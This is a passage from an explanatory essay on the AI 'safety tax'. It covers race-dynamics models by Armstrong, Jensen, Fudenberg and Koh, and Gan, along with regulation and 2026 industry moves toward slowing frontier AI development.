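The formula also assumes that all developers spend as much as they can. A company with money to spare could buy k times as much computing power and avoid the delay. Run-time overhead, such as that of a filter, mostly raises the price of using a model without delaying it.

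Gan's model is a useful check on the formula because its progress builds up over time instead of depending only on current computing power. In the model, three competing labs pass through a "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months for a lab that uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, and 22.1 months if the lab halves that share to 25%. The delay is 4.1 months, compared with six from the formula with g = 4, but it would approach six months in a longer race.

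A constant factor leaves the careful developer a fixed time behind, but if the factor grows with the system, the delay grows too. For example, a developer might train with weak supervision and always recover 80% of the performance gap. Under the straight-line rule, each tenfold increase in its computation would improve performance only as much as 0.8 of a tenfold increase would for a rival that trains on correct answers. The developer would fall another 0.2 years behind every year, however fast computing power grows, and would use up a three-month lead in 15 months.

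### Overhead that rises and falls

The factor could also rise and then fall. Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions plot the ratio of safety spending to capability spending needed to stay safe at each level of capability, and he expected this ratio to follow the same pattern.

He thought four features of the curve determine how hard it is to coordinate, and guessed at their order of importance. He put the height of the peak first. People should manage fairly easily if safety never needs more than 0.1% of what capability gets, but a peak of 1,000 times what capability gets would take very serious coordination. The other three, in order, are how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and the level the ratio settles at.

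A hypothetical example shows why a single total can't replace these four. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and its progress is proportional to what it spends on capability. If it spends 10% as much on safety as on capability for 33 months, it loses three months of progress. It also loses three months if it spends equal amounts on each for six months, or nine times as much on safety for a little over three. Developers could agree on the 10% years ahead and treat it as a routine expense. The ninefold ratio would require every competitor to spend 90% of its budget on safety at the same time, perhaps with little warning. It might still be easier to accept than a permanent tax, because people are more willing to make a sacrifice they know will end.

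The ratio also depends on how much risk people accept. Two governments that agree on the facts could still disagree about the necessary tax if one tolerates a 5% chance of disaster and the other only 0.1%.

In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) placed the peak of the safety tax at mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI somewhat exceeds people at research and strategic planning. He argued that systems about as capable as people have few ways to threaten human survival because they would struggle to build an independent base of power. By the time AI is vastly superhuman, earlier systems will probably have worked out how to align it. In between, AI may speed up capability research far more than safety research, because capability progress is easier to measure.

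Cotton-Barratt wasn't very confident in this picture. One commenter doubted that superintelligent AI would by default be any good at the philosophical side of safety work, putting the chance at 30% or 40%. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was relying only on a weaker skill, reasoning well about questions with factual answers that nobody can yet test. Because he expects the tax to peak later, he recommends starting now to prepare politically for a high one.

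### Models of races

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of how a race affects safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

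Full safety lowers a team's score by one point, which is a large loss relative to the differences in ability between teams when μ is small. A team that takes no safety precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in ability when μ is 1, but for only a third of the largest possible gap when μ is 3.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

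$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n} \quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or *s* = 1 if μ is at least *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The next table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1, from the formulas for this case and for two others in which teams have more information:

| Teams | μ | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
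|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Reducing the relative overhead of safety lowers the danger in every row, which supports Christiano's emphasis on keeping it low. When no team knows any ability, halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling μ. When every team knows all the abilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, *e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a team that is ahead by 0.25 therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.25.

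The teams in this model choose once and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let every competitor cause a disaster, and studied how the price of computing power affects safety. Each competitor divides its computation between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$, with

$$p = BX_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = AX_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

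A competitor with safety level $s$ avoids causing a disaster with probability $s/(1+s)$, and its chance of winning is its share of all competitors' total performance. The safety tax is represented by θ, which is high when better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. It can be negative if only safe systems perform well.

If a competitor doubles both kinds of computation, *s* changes by a factor of $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. If α and β are both 0.5, safety rises by 19% when θ is 0.5 but falls by 29% when θ is 2. Among identical competitors, cheaper computing power therefore makes the race safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. In the second case, a scheme that looks adequate while computation is expensive might fail once everyone can afford more.

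Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one competitor can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because that competitor can win easily and spend its remaining resources on safety. A modest subsidy can increase the risk. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary, explains that a small lead can be especially bad because the competitors who are behind may cut safety to catch up. Jensen considers discounts for developers who pass a safety audit more promising than changing prices for everyone.

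More recent models let competitors slow down and speed up in response to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate *g* (here a speed, not the growth of compute). The maximum speed of development is 1. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

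In this model, 1/*g* − 1 is the overhead in time, since a firm that keeps pace with safety research takes 1/*g* times as long as it would by racing. Suppose profits would grow by 6% a year if both firms raced, and *g* is two-thirds, an overhead of 50%. If both firms kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 4% a year. They would prefer this to racing once the risk of disaster from racing was equivalent to at least 2% a year. If faster safety research cut the overhead to 11%, a risk equivalent to 0.6% a year would be enough.

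Restraint requires each firm to resist pulling ahead while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh found that both firms can restrain themselves without a government if the risk is high enough. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can persist, and at low risk both firms race. Racing remains an equilibrium at low enough risk even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms possibly could, which makes the overhead close to zero. Low overhead therefore makes restraint more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

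The two models differ on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when no team knows anything about anyone's ability, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can't react to one another, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. When firms can react, secrecy lets one of them build a lead before the other notices. Real companies can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide.

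In Gan's model, three labs take 18 months to get through the takeoff period when they race and 69 months under a common rule that limits all of them. The probability of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the rule. These figures rest on a group of forecasters' judgments about one scenario, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan still finds that competition for the prize accounts for much of the difference when he starts from a 25% probability. The model also gives a reason to look beyond spending on safety, because the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6% if every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety but could still race.

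### Customers who want safety

Safety and competitiveness don't always conflict. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studied companies that build products on another company's language model, and found that competition generally led them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers.

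The company that supplies the model may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making its customers' products safer. Tsoy's analysis covers only fairly minor errors, not catastrophes. Buyers notice bad advice and can switch suppliers, but they can't easily tell whether a model carries a small risk of catastrophe.

Competition might even make up for poor motivation. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves a theorem that uses the ideal counterpart as its benchmark. A user, Alice, picks the best of several AI systems, each with its own goals. If some weighted mixture of those goals matches Alice's to within a margin ε, her utility in equilibrium is at most 2ε lower than it would be with a single perfectly aligned AI. For example, if one AI adviser favours one drug company and another favours its rival, competing to be chosen by Alice can push both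 towards the advice she needs. The theorem helps little if all the systems share the same bias, which is quite possible when developers train them in similar ways.

Where a developer gets the computing power for safety also affects how well it competes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from paying customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers keeps the lab's new models on schedule. In the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, this cut the chance to 51%, and customers lost about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18-month takeoff. The lab doesn't fall behind on capability, but its customers have a reason to leave, which is the problem Leike described.

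### Rules for everyone

Regulation can remove the competitive disadvantage without reducing the overhead. If every developer must use a scheme that makes systems 30% slower, none loses customers to a faster rival, but their systems remain just as far from the ideal counterpart. Tsoy found that minimum safety standards raise investment in safety, but strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the model's supplier out of the market.

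The industry's main agreement so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed it on 29 September 2026, committing to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each lab still has the same incentive to race. Audits could still lower the risk in other ways.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 AI industry employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". As reasons against a slowdown, the article reported that about 40% of the stock market depends on optimism about AI, and that American companies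 and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

Companies have asked for common rules too. *Pacing consensus* by Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. It did not specify where the thresholds would be or how a developer would pass. OpenAI also said that its own pause in training hurt it competitively, though it is hard to know how much.

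### Spending a lead

Until there are common rules, a developer that is ahead can use its lead to make its system safer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines a training method as competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead, and if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. By this standard, a method can be competitive only for the leader. If training computation grows tenfold a year, a developer with a six-month lead could use a method that needs twice the computation and still be ahead, but one with a three-month lead could not.

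The leading companies have disagreed about whether to use their leads in this way. Anthropic once promised to pause under certain conditions but withdrew the promise in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Anthropic argued that the world becomes less safe if one lab stops while its rivals continue. Gan's model only partly supports this. In the model, when one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down somewhat, so the risk falls, but by much less than under a common rule. Gan adds that the rivals' response depends on how the labs divide the prize, and that rivals might not slow down at all.

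*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that by August both Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, but neither was stopping. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

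A company that delays releasing a finished model loses sales, but it can still use the model for its own research and may even extend its technical lead. Delaying pretraining shrinks that lead. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, so a company that only withholds releases may avoid some of the overhead without removing the danger. Mills also reported that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If companies did so, customers and rivals would find it harder to see how far ahead the leaders were, and Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that this would make mutual restraint harder to sustain.
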